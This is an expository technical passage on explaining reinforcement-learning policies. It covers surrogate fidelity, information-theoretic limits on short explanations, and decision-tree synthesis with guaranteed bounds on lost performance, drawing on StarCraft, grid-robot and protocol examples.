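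Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods for extracting simple policies often optimize for reward at the expense of consistency with the original policy. In one task from the strategy game StarCraft II, explanations from VIPER, the tree-building method of Bastani and colleagues, succeeded about 40% of the time. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the simple policy's action probabilities and the original's. They report better consistency and play than earlier methods in three StarCraft II tasks.

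### Explaining a policy or replacing it

The logistic regression that explains the DQN agent poorly would make a good replacement for it. If engineers put the regression in control of the lander, its formulas would describe every action exactly, because they would be the policy. The regression also gets a higher return than the agent. Putting the tree in control would also give an exact description, but would lose more than half the return. For some small trees, a guarantee of epsilon-optimality limits this loss in advance.

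A replacement, even a better one, can't explain why the old policy acted as it did, which investigators need to know after an accident. Also, only a surrogate lets the owner keep the original policy in use.

A proof about a replacement policy doesn't carry over to the original. Bastani and colleagues proved that a decision tree never loses a simplified version of Pong, after they lengthened the paddle slightly to eliminate a counterexample. The network that the tree imitated also played perfectly in their tests, but the proof covers only the tree.

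Shortening a surrogate for display adds another difference between the explanation and the policy. Qian and colleagues cut their trees to a depth of three to make the diagrams readable, but the published scores are for the full trees. The scores therefore don't show how accurate the shortened trees are.

### Matching actions without matching reasons

The warehouse robot stops if a person is near, or if it is carrying a parcel and the aisle is blocked. Suppose again that its battery is low exactly when a person is near. A surrogate that replaces "a person is near" with "the battery is low" would match the robot's action in every recorded state and lose no value, but it would give the wrong reason for many of the stops.

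If all 16 combinations of the four features were weighted equally, agreement would fall to 62.5%, revealing the mistake. An engineer could also change the battery level alone and see whether the robot still stops. Xiong and colleagues built tests of this kind into their benchmark, where fidelity means that an explanation matches the agent's actual rationale. The tests mask or alter the features an explanation marks as important, check whether the agent's output changes, and then do the same for the features marked as unimportant.

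Masking a feature in these tests can create a state that would never occur, and Qian and colleagues warn that the resulting attributions may be unreliable. The tests also show only which features affect the output, and Liu and colleagues point out that two systems can produce the same outputs by different processes.

In one example from MsPacman, a language model turned a path through ReShap's tree into this explanation: the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. Of the recorded states that end at this leaf, 99.7% have action 7, so the tree predicts the action well there. But the thresholds come from the tree, and the percentage doesn't show that the network compares the same features with the same numbers.

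### Trust and accuracy

Qian and colleagues also ran a study with 50 participants, using only MsPacman and the tree for the PPO agent. Each participant answered four questions by working out the tree's action from a set of feature values, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers also recorded response times. They chart the results without stating averages, and conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust.

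An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action, so the study tested whether people could simulate the tree, not whether they could predict the network. Because the features had no names a player would recognise, a participant could follow every step correctly without learning anything about pellets or ghosts.

The questions also don't match the published tree well. They give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree first compares feature 13 with 0.81. Most of the values in the questions are in the thousands, while the worked examples from the same game have feature values below 13. Participants may have used a different version of the tree.

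High trust ratings would not show that the tree describes the agent accurately. Xiong and colleagues warn that relying too much on human ratings can reward persuasive explanations, because people tend to prefer simple ones. A more informative study would give one group a tree with high agreement and another an equally simple tree with low agreement, let both groups watch the agent play, and check whether the second group trusted its tree less.

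## Why a shorter explanation must lose accuracy, and when the loss is small

A policy that takes the same action in every state can be described in a few words, however many states there are. But most possible policies have no description much shorter than their full table of states and actions, and any much shorter explanation of one must be wrong in a large share of states. A counting argument proves this, though it covers all possible policies, and the policies that agents learn are a small and unusual selection of them.

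### More policies than short descriptions

The argument has four premises:

1. An explanation of a policy is another function that gives an action for every state, and it is accurate if most of its actions match the policy's.
2. An explanation is simple if it has a short description.
3. There are few short descriptions.
4. There are far more policies, and each explanation is accurate for only a tiny share of them.

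It follows that most policies have no explanation that is both simple and accurate.

Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe the state and the agent has two actions. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and a policy can assign either action to each, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ policies. There are only 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 descriptions of at most k bits, so descriptions of up to a million bits can cover fewer than one policy in 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵. An arbitrary policy needs about one bit for each state, which is as much memory as 131,000 characters of plain text. A cleverer notation can change which policies get short descriptions, but it can't increase the number of short descriptions available.

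Allowing mistakes shortens explanations less than one might expect. If an explanation may be wrong in up to 10% of states, it can serve for up to 2⁴⁹¹⁷⁷⁸ policies. Covering all the policies still takes at least 2⁵⁵⁶⁷⁹⁸ explanations, and specifying one of them takes about 557,000 bits. Fewer than one policy in 10²³⁹ has an explanation of 556,000 bits or less that is right in at least 90% of states.

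The same number comes from rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's account of how few bits can describe some data if part of the description may be wrong. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, derives the formula for a long series of fair coin tosses, which is what the actions of a randomly chosen policy amount to. If a share D of the tosses may be wrong, the minimum number of bits per toss is

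R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

| States where the explanation may be wrong | Bits per state | Total bits for 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 964,000 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 557,000 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 198,000 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 30,000 |

With two actions, a one-line explanation that always gives the policy's more common action is right in at least half the states. For a typical policy, raising accuracy from 50% to just 60% takes an explanation of 30,000 bits.

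Leaving out a fifth of a table's rows and guessing them gives about 10% errors but still takes 839,000 bits. Getting down to 557,000 bits at the same error rate requires describing many states together by choosing, from a fixed collection, a pattern that nearly matches them all. Krishnamachari's smallest example uses blocks of two tosses. Recording the first toss and guessing the second takes half a bit per toss and gives 25% errors, and no other one-bit code for two tosses does better. The limit at that error rate is 0.189 bits per toss, which only much longer blocks can approach.

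### Bounds for a particular policy

The count describes typical policies, but an engineer needs to explain a particular one. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) therefore measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits. No algorithm can calculate the length for every function, but the length of any program that computes the function is an upper limit.

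According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, an explanation must disagree with the model somewhere if its shortest program is clearly shorter than the model's. If the two agreed everywhere, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model would be just as simple. But the theorem guarantees only that they disagree on at least one state, and one wrong state out of 1,048,576 leaves agreement above 99.9999%.

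Rao adds that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero, which is false if some states have no weight in the average. Suppose a policy follows a simple rule in every state that occurs and a long list of arbitrary actions in states that never occur. The rule alone is far simpler than the policy and has an average error of zero.

An earlier paper by Vereshchagin and Vitányi, *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, leads to a more informative bound. An explanation and a list of the states where it is wrong are together enough to reconstruct a two-action policy. With N states, the list takes at most about N × H(D) bits, so

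length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the policy − N × H(D)

apart from small terms. If our 20-feature policy has a complexity of 600,000 bits, an explanation with 10% errors needs at least 108,000. If its complexity is below 492,000 bits, the right-hand side is negative and the bound excludes nothing.

For large problems, the bound is nearly always negative. For example, a 200-megabyte network (1.6 billion bits) might choose between two actions using 60 yes-or-no features. Its complexity can't be much more than 1.6 billion bits, but there are about 10¹⁸ states, and a list of exceptions for 10% of them could take 5 × 10¹⁷ bits. The bound becomes positive only if the explanation is allowed to be wrong in fewer than about four states per hundred billion. So counting doesn't rule out a very short explanation that matches this network in 90% of states, but it doesn't show that one exists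 either.

For nearly all random policies with 20 features, every explanation of up to about 189,000 bits is wrong in at least a quarter of states. Rao's proof establishes this, and the rate-distortion formula extends the result to about 198,000 bits. Rao's theorem is too strong because it covers explanations up to almost the full length of the table. An explanation can list the actions for 60% of the states and give the more common action in the rest, which makes it wrong in at most 20% of all states. This takes about 629,000 bits, well within the theorem's limit.

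### Sudden gains and simple patterns

Rao also concludes that, for smooth functions, each extra bit eventually brings a smaller gain in accuracy. The theorem holds only because the error is zero once the explanation is as long as the shortest program for the function, so it guarantees nothing about shorter explanations.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that error can fall very unevenly as an explanation gets longer. For some policies with 20 features, the error of the best explanation falls to a third at about 86,000 bits, then to a sixth with hardly any more bits. So even if an engineer finds that a slightly larger surrogate is no better, a still larger one may help.

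The loss is small when a policy consists of a simple pattern and some scattered exceptions. Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate this with a picture of a cross with random specks added. With a practical compression program used in place of Kolmogorov complexity, an exact description of the speckled picture took about 3,100 bits. The best description of about 250 bits reproduced the original, clean cross with only three wrong pixels. Longer descriptions used the extra bits to encode the specks.

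An exception in a policy may be the one state where the usual action causes an accident, but a compression program can't distinguish it from noise, such as the specks in a picture.

### Smooth functions with many inputs

Some policies output a quantity, such as the force of a motor, instead of choosing from a list. Rao considers functions whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose outputs at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. One can explain such a function by dividing the input space into equal cells and recording one output for each. With L equal to 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, Rao's construction uses 10,000 cells for four inputs and 38 billion for nine.

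Rao concludes that explanation length grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the construction shows only that exponentially many cells are enough, not that they are necessary. A function that always outputs 0.5 meets the smoothness condition for any number of inputs, and one number explains it. The same function refutes the theorem that Rao offers as a lower bound, because the theorem implies that no short explanation of it can be exact. Even if that theorem were true, the length it requires would grow only in proportion to the number of inputs.

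Counting does prove that, for the hardest smooth functions, the length of the explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose each side of the input space is divided into four, and the output in each cell either rises to 0.125 in the middle or falls to −0.125. Two functions that make different choices in a cell differ by 0.25 at its middle, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. With ten inputs there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, as many as the states in the first example, and most of these functions need an explanation of about a million bits. Each further input multiplies that length by four.

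Rao's most useful result is that the number of cells needed for a given accuracy depends on the inputs that actually occur. Suppose a robot arm has nine sensor readings that all depend smoothly on two joint angles. The readings that can occur form a two-dimensional surface, so halving the allowed error multiplies the number of cells by about four, instead of by 512 as it would if all nine readings varied independently. Rao states this for any model, but the proof only works for smooth ones. The explanation may also be completely wrong for readings off the surface, such as those from a broken sensor.

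### Explaining only the neighbourhood of one state

An explanation that has to hold only near one state can't need more bits than one that holds everywhere, because the global explanation would also work near that state. Rao proves this and makes the much stronger claim that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size.

This is correct for a small neighbourhood. If L is 1 and the allowed error is 0.1, the output can't change by more than 0.1 within a distance of 0.1, so a single number is enough. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the region into small balls, each with its own output, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those outputs. A neighbourhood that includes the whole space is a counterexample, because most of the functions with a rise or fall in each cell need about a million bits to describe over that neighbourhood.

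Where the claim holds, the explanation amounts to "the output is about the same nearby". That is true of every smooth function and gives no reason for the output. A sufficient reason is more informative, but some decisions have no short one, as with the earlier odd-or-even rule for 30 switches.

### Learned policies are not random

The most important objection to the counting argument is that training doesn't pick policies at random. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. They gave the networks random parameters 100 million times and measured how far each resulting list of 128 outputs, one for each possible input, could be compressed.

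The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, but the chance that an ordinary network computes any particular one roughly halves, so simple and complex functions came up about equally often. A random choice among all functions would almost never give a simple one. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) found a similar bias towards simple functions in small random networks, and *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proved it for perceptrons, the simplest kind of network.

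Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training data perfectly, and one picked at random does no better than guessing on the other inputs. The ordinary networks did much better than guessing when the target function was simple. When the researchers drew the initial parameters from a much wider range, which makes a network's behaviour chaotic, the bias toward simple functions was weaker. These networks tended to learn functions more complex than the correct one, and made more mistakes on simple targets.

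This is good evidence that the count for random policies is too pessimistic for trained networks. But the networks were tiny and learned from correct answers, not from rewards. A bias towards simple functions also can't make a complex task simple, and all the networks did badly on very complex targets. If good play requires an irregular policy, as in Liberatore's satisfiability game, an agent has to learn a complex policy or play less well.

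### A short description can be hard to follow

Rao measures the mental effort needed to understand a function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. This is a poor measure because it ignores how long the program takes to run. Thompson's table for the queen-and-rook ending has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program containing the rules of chess can generate every entry. That program is an exact explanation by Rao's definition, but nobody can run it in their head, so it falls outside Michie's human window.

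The impossibility results still hold despite this objection because, as Suzuki and Wang (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, they need only the weaker assumption that people can't follow a very long explanation. A long text may be easy to follow if it is repetitive, but then it has a short equivalent, such as "Write 01 a million times". So a policy with no short description has no readable one either, though having a short description doesn't guarantee that a policy is readable.

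### Leaving out rare states

The table of bits counts every state equally, but an agent may spend nearly all its time in a few of them. Suppose the agent with 20 features spends 99% of its steps in 1,000 states. Each of those states takes 20 bits to identify and one more bit to give the action, so 21,000 bits are enough to match the policy on at least 99% of steps. Matching a typical policy on 99% of all states would take 964,000 bits.

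Some mistakes can also do more harm than others. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) applies rate-distortion theory to a system that must choose actions based on a compressed description of its situation. The description needs to keep only the distinctions that change the action, and it can allow wrong actions as long as their expected loss stays below a set limit. By this standard, a surrogate for the grid robot could give the wrong move in any cell from which the robot can recover without penalty.

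A small expected loss can still include rare, severe mistakes. A mistake that loses 1,000 points once in a million steps has the same expected loss per step as one that loses a tenth of a point every hundred steps. Someone approving a system for release may accept the second but not the first. The estimate also depends on how often each state has come up in the past. If the warehouse changes its layout, the agent may spend most of its time in states that the explanation left out.

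### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) reaches a similar conclusion without counting bits, arguing in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere. If the explanation matched the black box perfectly, the two would be equal, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who doesn't know which cases are wrong can't rely on the explanation for any of them.

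Rudin also warns that an explanation can match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's model could predict the scores fairly well even if COMPAS does not use race.

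To judge whether an explanation is simpler, the complexity gap theorem compares it with the shortest program for the same function, which may be far shorter than the network that computes it. For example, if a network with millions of parameters computes "stop if a person is near", that sentence is an exact explanation. Rudin accepts that this can happen but concludes that the original model would then be interpretable and the short version could replace it. That is right once someone has found the short version and proved that it matches the network, but both steps can take an enormous amount of computation.

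An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. "The robot stopped because a person was near" is exact for the eight states it covers and does not apply to the others. A surrogate could likewise give rules for 90% of states and mark the rest as unexplained. The user would then know where not to rely on it, provided that the boundary between explained and unexplained states is easy to describe.

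Suzuki and Wang prove that an AI system can't combine a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. If a system predicts the right outputs well, an exact explanation of it is also a compressed description of those outputs. If the outputs are complex even when the input is known, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts that matter for the application.

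The theorem is restrictive for systems that write long texts, but it rules out almost nothing for a policy with four actions, because two bits are enough to name the right action in any state. It also covers only completely faithful explanations, so it sets no limit on those with a few errors.

Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start. Three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes application may require a black box but had not encountered one in healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability or finance. Most of this evidence comes from single predictions based on data with meaningful features, where simple and complex models often perform about equally well. A policy's actions also affect which states come next, so a simple model that is nearly as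 accurate on single decisions may still earn much less reward.

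## Small decision trees with a guaranteed limit on lost performance

When engineers have a complete model of a decision problem, they can calculate how much reward a simple policy would lose before using it. Several programs written since 2015 use this calculation to find small decision trees. In the most recent ones, the user chooses a margin, epsilon (ε), and the program searches for a small tree whose value is within ε of the best achievable. The tree replaces the optimal policy instead of imitating it, so it describes the agent's behaviour exactly.

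### Building a tree one question at a time

Most of these programs build trees greedily. They pick the best question for the root, split the states by the answer, and repeat this on each group until all the states in a group have the same action. The best question is usually the one that leaves the most uniform groups. The program dtControl, which Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, introduced, measures uniformity by entropy:

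Entropy = −Σ pₐ × log₂ pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of states in the group with action a. The entropy is zero if all the states have the same action. The full tree for the three-by-four grid gives "right" in three cells, "left" in three, "down" in two and "up" in one, so the entropy is 1.89.

| First question | Entropy of the "yes" group | Entropy of the "no" group |
|---|---|---|
| Is the robot in the bottom row? | 0 | 1.46 |
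| Is it in the first column? | 0.92 | 1.46 |
| Is it in the last column? | 0 | 1.56 |

The comparison selects the bottom row first. Repeating it on the other six cells selects the first column and then the last, which gives the same three-question tree as before.

Greedy building can fail when no single question helps. Suppose a robot goes left if exactly one of two switches, A and B, is on, and a third switch, C, has no effect. Asking about any one switch leaves both groups evenly split between left and right, so A and B rank no higher than C. If the tree starts with C, it ends up with seven questions instead of three. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) note in *SPOT* that greedy methods can do arbitrarily badly in some cases.

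### Why the smallest tree is hard to find

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the smallest decision tree is NP-complete. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) adapts their proof to MDPs. The adapted proof starts from the NP-complete problem of choosing triples from a given collection so that every number appears exactly once.

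For a puzzle with nine numbers, the MDP is a chain of 12 states, one for each number plus three extra. Each state has its own correct action and any other action leads to failure, so the tree needs a separate leaf for every state. The tree can test whether the state belongs to a particular triple or is one particular state.

The puzzle has a solution exactly when a tree of depth five can separate all 12 states. On the branch where every answer is "no", each question about a triple removes at most three states. Three triples that don't overlap remove all nine numbers, and two more questions separate the three extra states. If the triples overlap, at least four states are left, and two questions that each pick out one state can't separate four.

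With 60 numbers and 100 triples, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose the 20 triples. Finding an optimal policy from a full table takes only polynomial time, so the problem is hard because the tree must be small.

### One fixed policy or any good policy

A program can look for a tree that reproduces a given policy, which Andriushchenko and colleagues call the mapping problem. It can also look for the best policy that fits in a tree of a given size, which they call the synthesis problem.

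In one example, a robot in a slippery maze has to reach the exit in as few steps as possible. Each move has a 10% chance of taking it to an unintended neighbouring cell. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree that represents it has depth 4, so choosing a move can require answering four questions. The best policy with a tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, about 4% more.

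The shallower tree steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped corner of the maze and handles that corner badly. In one cell, the robot pushes against a wall until it happens to slip into the cell above. A mapping program could not have found this tree because it starts from the optimal policy, which handles the corner properly.

Synthesis can also help when no loss is allowed. Many problems have several optimal policies, and a standard solver returns one of them regardless of how simple it is. In some of Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments, a tree of depth 2 could represent an optimal policy, while even a tree of depth 5 could not represent the one the solver returned.

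### From debugging protocols to dtControl

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) wrote *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* to help engineers debug systems such as network protocols. The "policy" here is a sequence of choices that leads the protocol into an error. They argued that a simple policy that reaches the error almost as often as possible is more useful for debugging than a huge description of the policy that reaches it most often.

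The method defines a state's importance as the probability that a run passes through it, given that the run ends in the error. It estimates this probability from 10,000 simulated runs and gives important states more weight in the training data. It then merges leaves with few examples as long as the loss stays within about 1%. For a protocol that controls access to shared resources and has about 10¹³ states, the resulting tree had 19 nodes and lost 0.7% of the optimal value. The method's weakness is that the simulations may miss a rare state that matters.

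Ashok and colleagues designed dtControl for safety-critical controllers, where they did not want to risk such errors. It solves the mapping problem exactly, but when a controller permits several safe actions in each state, it can choose among them. In one example, the controller for a building with ten rooms and two heaters has a table of 26,244 states. When they fixed one action for each state in advance, the standard method produced a tree with 2,703 questions. dtControl needed only three because it chose among the safe actions while building the tree. Ashok and colleagues also showed that the building needs temperature sensors in only two rooms.

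Choosing among safe actions can worsen performance on goals that the definition of "safe" leaves out. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a cruise control that must never hit the car in front and should preferably stay close to it. The controller's table has 300,000 lines, and the standard tree has 987 nodes. A tree with three nodes is also safe, but it only slows the car to its minimum speed. A tree with 11 nodes, which uses questions based on the equations of motion, keeps all the safe choices and the best performance, and it was clear enough to reveal a bug in the model.

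### Searching through sets of trees

dtPaynt, a program by Andriushchenko and colleagues, solves the synthesis problem. A tree of depth 2 has ten unknowns: a variable and a threshold for each of its three questions, and an action for each of its four leaves. For a given policy, dtPaynt writes one condition per state, which requires the leaf for that state to give the policy's action. It passes these conditions to an SMT solver, a program that looks for numbers that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The solver either finds a suitable tree or proves that none exists.

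This settles the question for one policy, but there are far too many trees to test individually. With ten variables, 100 thresholds for each and five actions, there are about 6 × 10¹¹ ways to fill in a tree of depth 2 and 10⁵⁶ for depth 4. So dtPaynt works with whole sets of trees:

1. It starts with all trees of the chosen depth and works out which actions they allow in each state.
2. It computes the best policy that uses only those actions, even if no single tree can represent it. No tree in the set can do better than this policy.
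3. If the policy is no better than the best tree found so far, it discards the whole set.
4. Otherwise, it asks the solver whether a tree in the set represents the policy. If so, that tree is the best in the set.
5. If not, the solver identifies a few states whose actions no tree in the set can combine. The program uses them to choose one unknown, such as the threshold in the top question, splits the set into two by its value, and repeats the procedure on each part.

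In the maze, for example, once the program has a tree that takes 13.3 steps, it can discard any set whose best policy takes 13.5.

If this search finishes, it proves that no tree of that depth is better than the one it found. In most of the experiments, it reached the 20-minute limit first. The program then returned the best tree so far and its calculated value, but a better tree might exist. Other programs, including *SPOT*, express the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared dtPaynt with an earlier program of this type, OMDT. The two did about equally well on small problems, but OMDT did not do better on any of the 11 larger ones.

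For a protocol in which computers have to reach a consensus, dtPaynt found a tree with ten questions, 38 times fewer than dtControl's. dtPaynt's tree scored 0.93 on a scale where 0 is choosing at random and 1 is the optimal policy. In a larger maze, its tree was 25 times smaller than dtControl's but scored only 0.76, because good policies there needed trees deeper than eight levels.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also used dtPaynt to shrink trees that dtControl had already built. One tree was for a model of a protocol for sharing a communication line, which had 1.5 million states. dtPaynt found no good small tree for this model on its own, and dtControl's tree had 236 questions. They then applied dtPaynt to one part of dtControl's tree at a time, replacing 24 parts in half an hour. The final tree had 22 questions and lost less than 1% of the performance. The same method shrank the tree for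 a consensus protocol less, from 841 questions to 452.

Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues (2025), in *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs*, turned this combination into a program called dtNESt. It builds a tree with dtControl, shrinks parts of it with dtPaynt and feeds the result back to both. dtNESt works on much larger problems than a search for the best possible tree does, but unlike that search, it doesn't prove that its tree is the best.

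### Finding the choices that matter

*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a version of dtControl that accepts a limit on lost value. This version first passes a description of the MDP to Storm, a model checker, which calculates the optimal value and an optimal policy. It then replaces the policy's single action in each state with a set of permitted actions, so that more states can share a leaf.

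Permitting every action with the best value can produce a policy that never reaches the goal. Suppose a robot is trying to get out of two adjoining rooms, with a door between them and an exit at the far end of each. From either room, it can go outside or into the other room. Both moves have the best possible value, because the robot can still get out afterwards. But a robot that always chooses the door between the rooms will never leave.

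The program therefore permits an action only if it has the best value and some chance of bringing the agent closer to the goal. If all the actions in a state have the same value, the program also permits a random choice. A robot that chooses at random will eventually leave, so a single leaf covers both rooms. A tree that always sent the robot to the nearest exit would need a question and two leaves.

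The next step removes states in which the choice hardly matters.

| Rule | When the program ignores a state |
|---|---|
| All actions permitted | Every available action is in the permitted set |
| Unreachability | No permitted policy reaches the state from the start |
| Dominance | Whatever the agent does, it ends up in the same later state, with the same reward on the way |
| Agency | The best and worst possible behaviour from this state onwards differ in value by less than ε |

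When value is the probability of reaching a goal, agency is

Agency(s) = highest probability from s − lowest probability from s

The lowest probability assumes that the agent makes the worst choice in this state and in every later one. If the agent reaches the goal with a probability between 0.4000 and 0.4005 whatever it does, the state's agency is 0.0005. With ε set to 0.001, the tree can give any action there. Ignoring many such states still lowers the probability of reaching the goal by no more than ε in total, because the worst case for the first one the agent enters already includes all later mistakes.

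Agency is a stricter measure than Bastani and colleagues' gap, which accounts for only one wrong action. The gap is zero in seven of the nine cells of the three-by-four grid, whereas agency is 1 in all nine, because from each cell the robot can either reach the good exit with certainty or avoid it forever. One wrong move next to the good exit does no lasting harm, but a tree that prescribes the wrong move there will prescribe it every time the robot is in that cell.

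In Kinská and colleagues' experiments, these rules left less than 1% of the states on average. For one version of the line-sharing protocol, 37 of 66,718 states remained. Most of this reduction does not depend on ε, since a larger ε barely increased the number of states that the agency rule removed.

### Stopping early, pruning and checking

The program then builds a tree greedily from the remaining states. It can take its possible questions from the conditions in the model's own rules. It can also weight states by how often simulated runs visit them, by their agency, or by how much harm one wrong action would do.

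To keep the tree small, the program stops splitting a group once its entropy falls below 0.5 and gives the group the action with the most weighted votes. This can lose more than ε, so Storm calculates the tree's value. If the loss is too large, the program lowers the threshold by 0.1 and builds a new tree. If a sixth attempt is needed, the threshold is zero and the tree follows the permitted actions exactly.

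Finally, the program prunes trees with fewer than 50 nodes. For each question that leads only to leaves, it tries putting a single leaf in the question's place, and Storm calculates the value of each shortened tree. The program keeps the best one and repeats this until every further cut would exceed the limit. With no loss allowed, pruning made the trees 16–30% smaller on average, depending on the initial set of permitted actions. With ε set to 0.01, it made them 42–58% smaller.

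Storm's checks ensure that the shortcuts don't reduce performance by more than ε. Brázdil and colleagues' method also ignored rarely visited states, and when Kinská and colleagues reimplemented it, some of its trees lost more than ε.

### A robot on a hillside

Kinská and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot on a grid that slopes down to the south. The robot has to avoid obstacles on its way to a place that needs repairs. Whichever way it tries to move, it has a 10% chance of sliding south instead.

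| Tree | Nodes | Questions | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state of the optimal policy | 33 | 16 | 0 |
| Only states where the choice matters | 21 | 10 | 0 |
| Small loss allowed | 5 | 2 | 0.001 |

The optimal policy never enters the first column, for example, so the tree with 21 nodes doesn't need to cover it. With ε set to 0.001, the tree shrinks to three instructions: go up to the top edge, then right to the side, then down. These instructions are not quite optimal, because on its way up the robot can repeatedly slide towards an obstacle when it would be safer to move right, but they cause at most one additional failure in 1,000 attempts.

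This tree is easy to remember, but a reader would need one of the larger trees to learn when the optimal policy moves right to avoid an obstacle.

### Results on 38 benchmarks

Kinská and colleagues tested the program on 38 problems, mostly network protocols and other distributed algorithms. Most of the problems had between 40,000 and 500,000 states. For each problem, they ran 12 versions of the method and kept the smallest tree. They consider a tree small enough to explain if it has up to 15 nodes, which means at most seven questions.

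| Allowed loss (ε) | Problems with a tree of at most 15 nodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 38 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 28 of 38 |
| 10⁻² | 30 of 38 |

The increase from 15 to 28 small trees overstates the effect of allowing a tiny loss. With ε set to 0, the program gave no result for ten problems, because Storm's policy was not exactly optimal when Storm rechecked it. With ε set to 10⁻⁶, four of these ten needed more than 15 nodes, so up to six of the 13 additional small trees may come from problems that had no tree before.

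The improvement over older programs is clearer. The new trees were always smaller than dtControl 2's, and on 12 problems they were more than 100 times smaller. They were never larger than dtNESt's on problems that both programs solved. The comparison with dtNESt is not quite equal, because Kinská and colleagues ran it without any allowed loss. When they allowed a loss, dtNESt mostly failed.

At the loosest setting, eight problems still had no tree with 15 nodes or fewer. The smallest tree for the number of steps in a consensus protocol had 435 nodes.

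### Trees with a single node

At the loosest setting, 18 of the 38 trees had only one node. Such a tree assigns the same action to every state, and the agent chooses at random wherever that action is unavailable. Kinská and colleagues say that no one had previously observed that such policies are nearly optimal for so many of the problems. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found one-node trees that were optimal for two of these protocols, including a version of one with a million states.

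Some of these trees are so small because the choices they describe don't affect the result. In one protocol, ten processes pass tokens to their neighbours until only one token is left. A scheduler chooses which process moves next, and dtControl 2 needed 1,317 nodes to describe the scheduler's choices. But the protocol ends with one token with probability 1 whatever the scheduler does, so the new program removed every state. An engineer can learn something important about the protocol from this, but not how to schedule it well.

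The tree for the line-sharing protocol changes more gradually. When the aim is to deliver two stations' messages as quickly as possible, dtControl 2 produces 125 nodes and dtNESt 25. The new program needs five with ε set to 10⁻⁶. If the first station is starting or sending, the tree lets it finish when the line is free of collisions and otherwise triggers collision detection. In all other cases, the second station goes next. Raising ε to 10⁻² reduces the tree to three nodes and removes the branch for collisions. An engineer studying collisions would need the five-node tree, even though the three-node tree is almost as fast.

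Random choices also make a tree less informative than its size suggests. To predict the agent's next action from a one-node tree, a person has to know which actions are available in the current state. If the named action is not among them, the agent chooses at random, so nobody can predict its choice. The tree still describes this partly random policy exactly.

### The limits of the guarantee

All these methods need a model with the probability of every transition. The guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the model is accurate, and no such model is available for many agents that learn by trial and error. Model size is also a limit. Twenty yes-or-no variables already give about a million states, close to the largest model on which Andriushchenko and colleagues tested dtPaynt.

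The guarantee covers only the value from the initial state. On the three-by-four grid, a tree with one question is enough for a robot that starts in the top left corner. The tree sends the robot right in the bottom row and left everywhere else. If steps carry no penalty, this is optimal, because the robot never enters the bad exit and eventually reaches the good one. But from the top right corner, this tree loses 0.22 in value, as the shortened grid tree does. Likewise, the guarantee for the hillside robot's trees doesn't cover a robot that starts in the first column.

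The one-question tree is also much slower, which doesn't lower its value because the definition of value leaves out time. The robot starts by pushing left against the edge until it slips down, so it needs 30 moves on average to reach the bottom row, compared with fewer than three under the original tree. A search for the smallest tree will tend to find such policies unless the reward includes time, wear and anything else that matters.

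Because ε is an absolute amount, it can also be too loose for rare events. In one of Brázdil and colleagues' examples, the highest possible probability of the error was 0.009. With ε = 0.01, a policy that never caused the error would be within the limit, but an engineer would learn nothing about the bug from it. They avoided this problem by measuring the loss relative to the optimal value.

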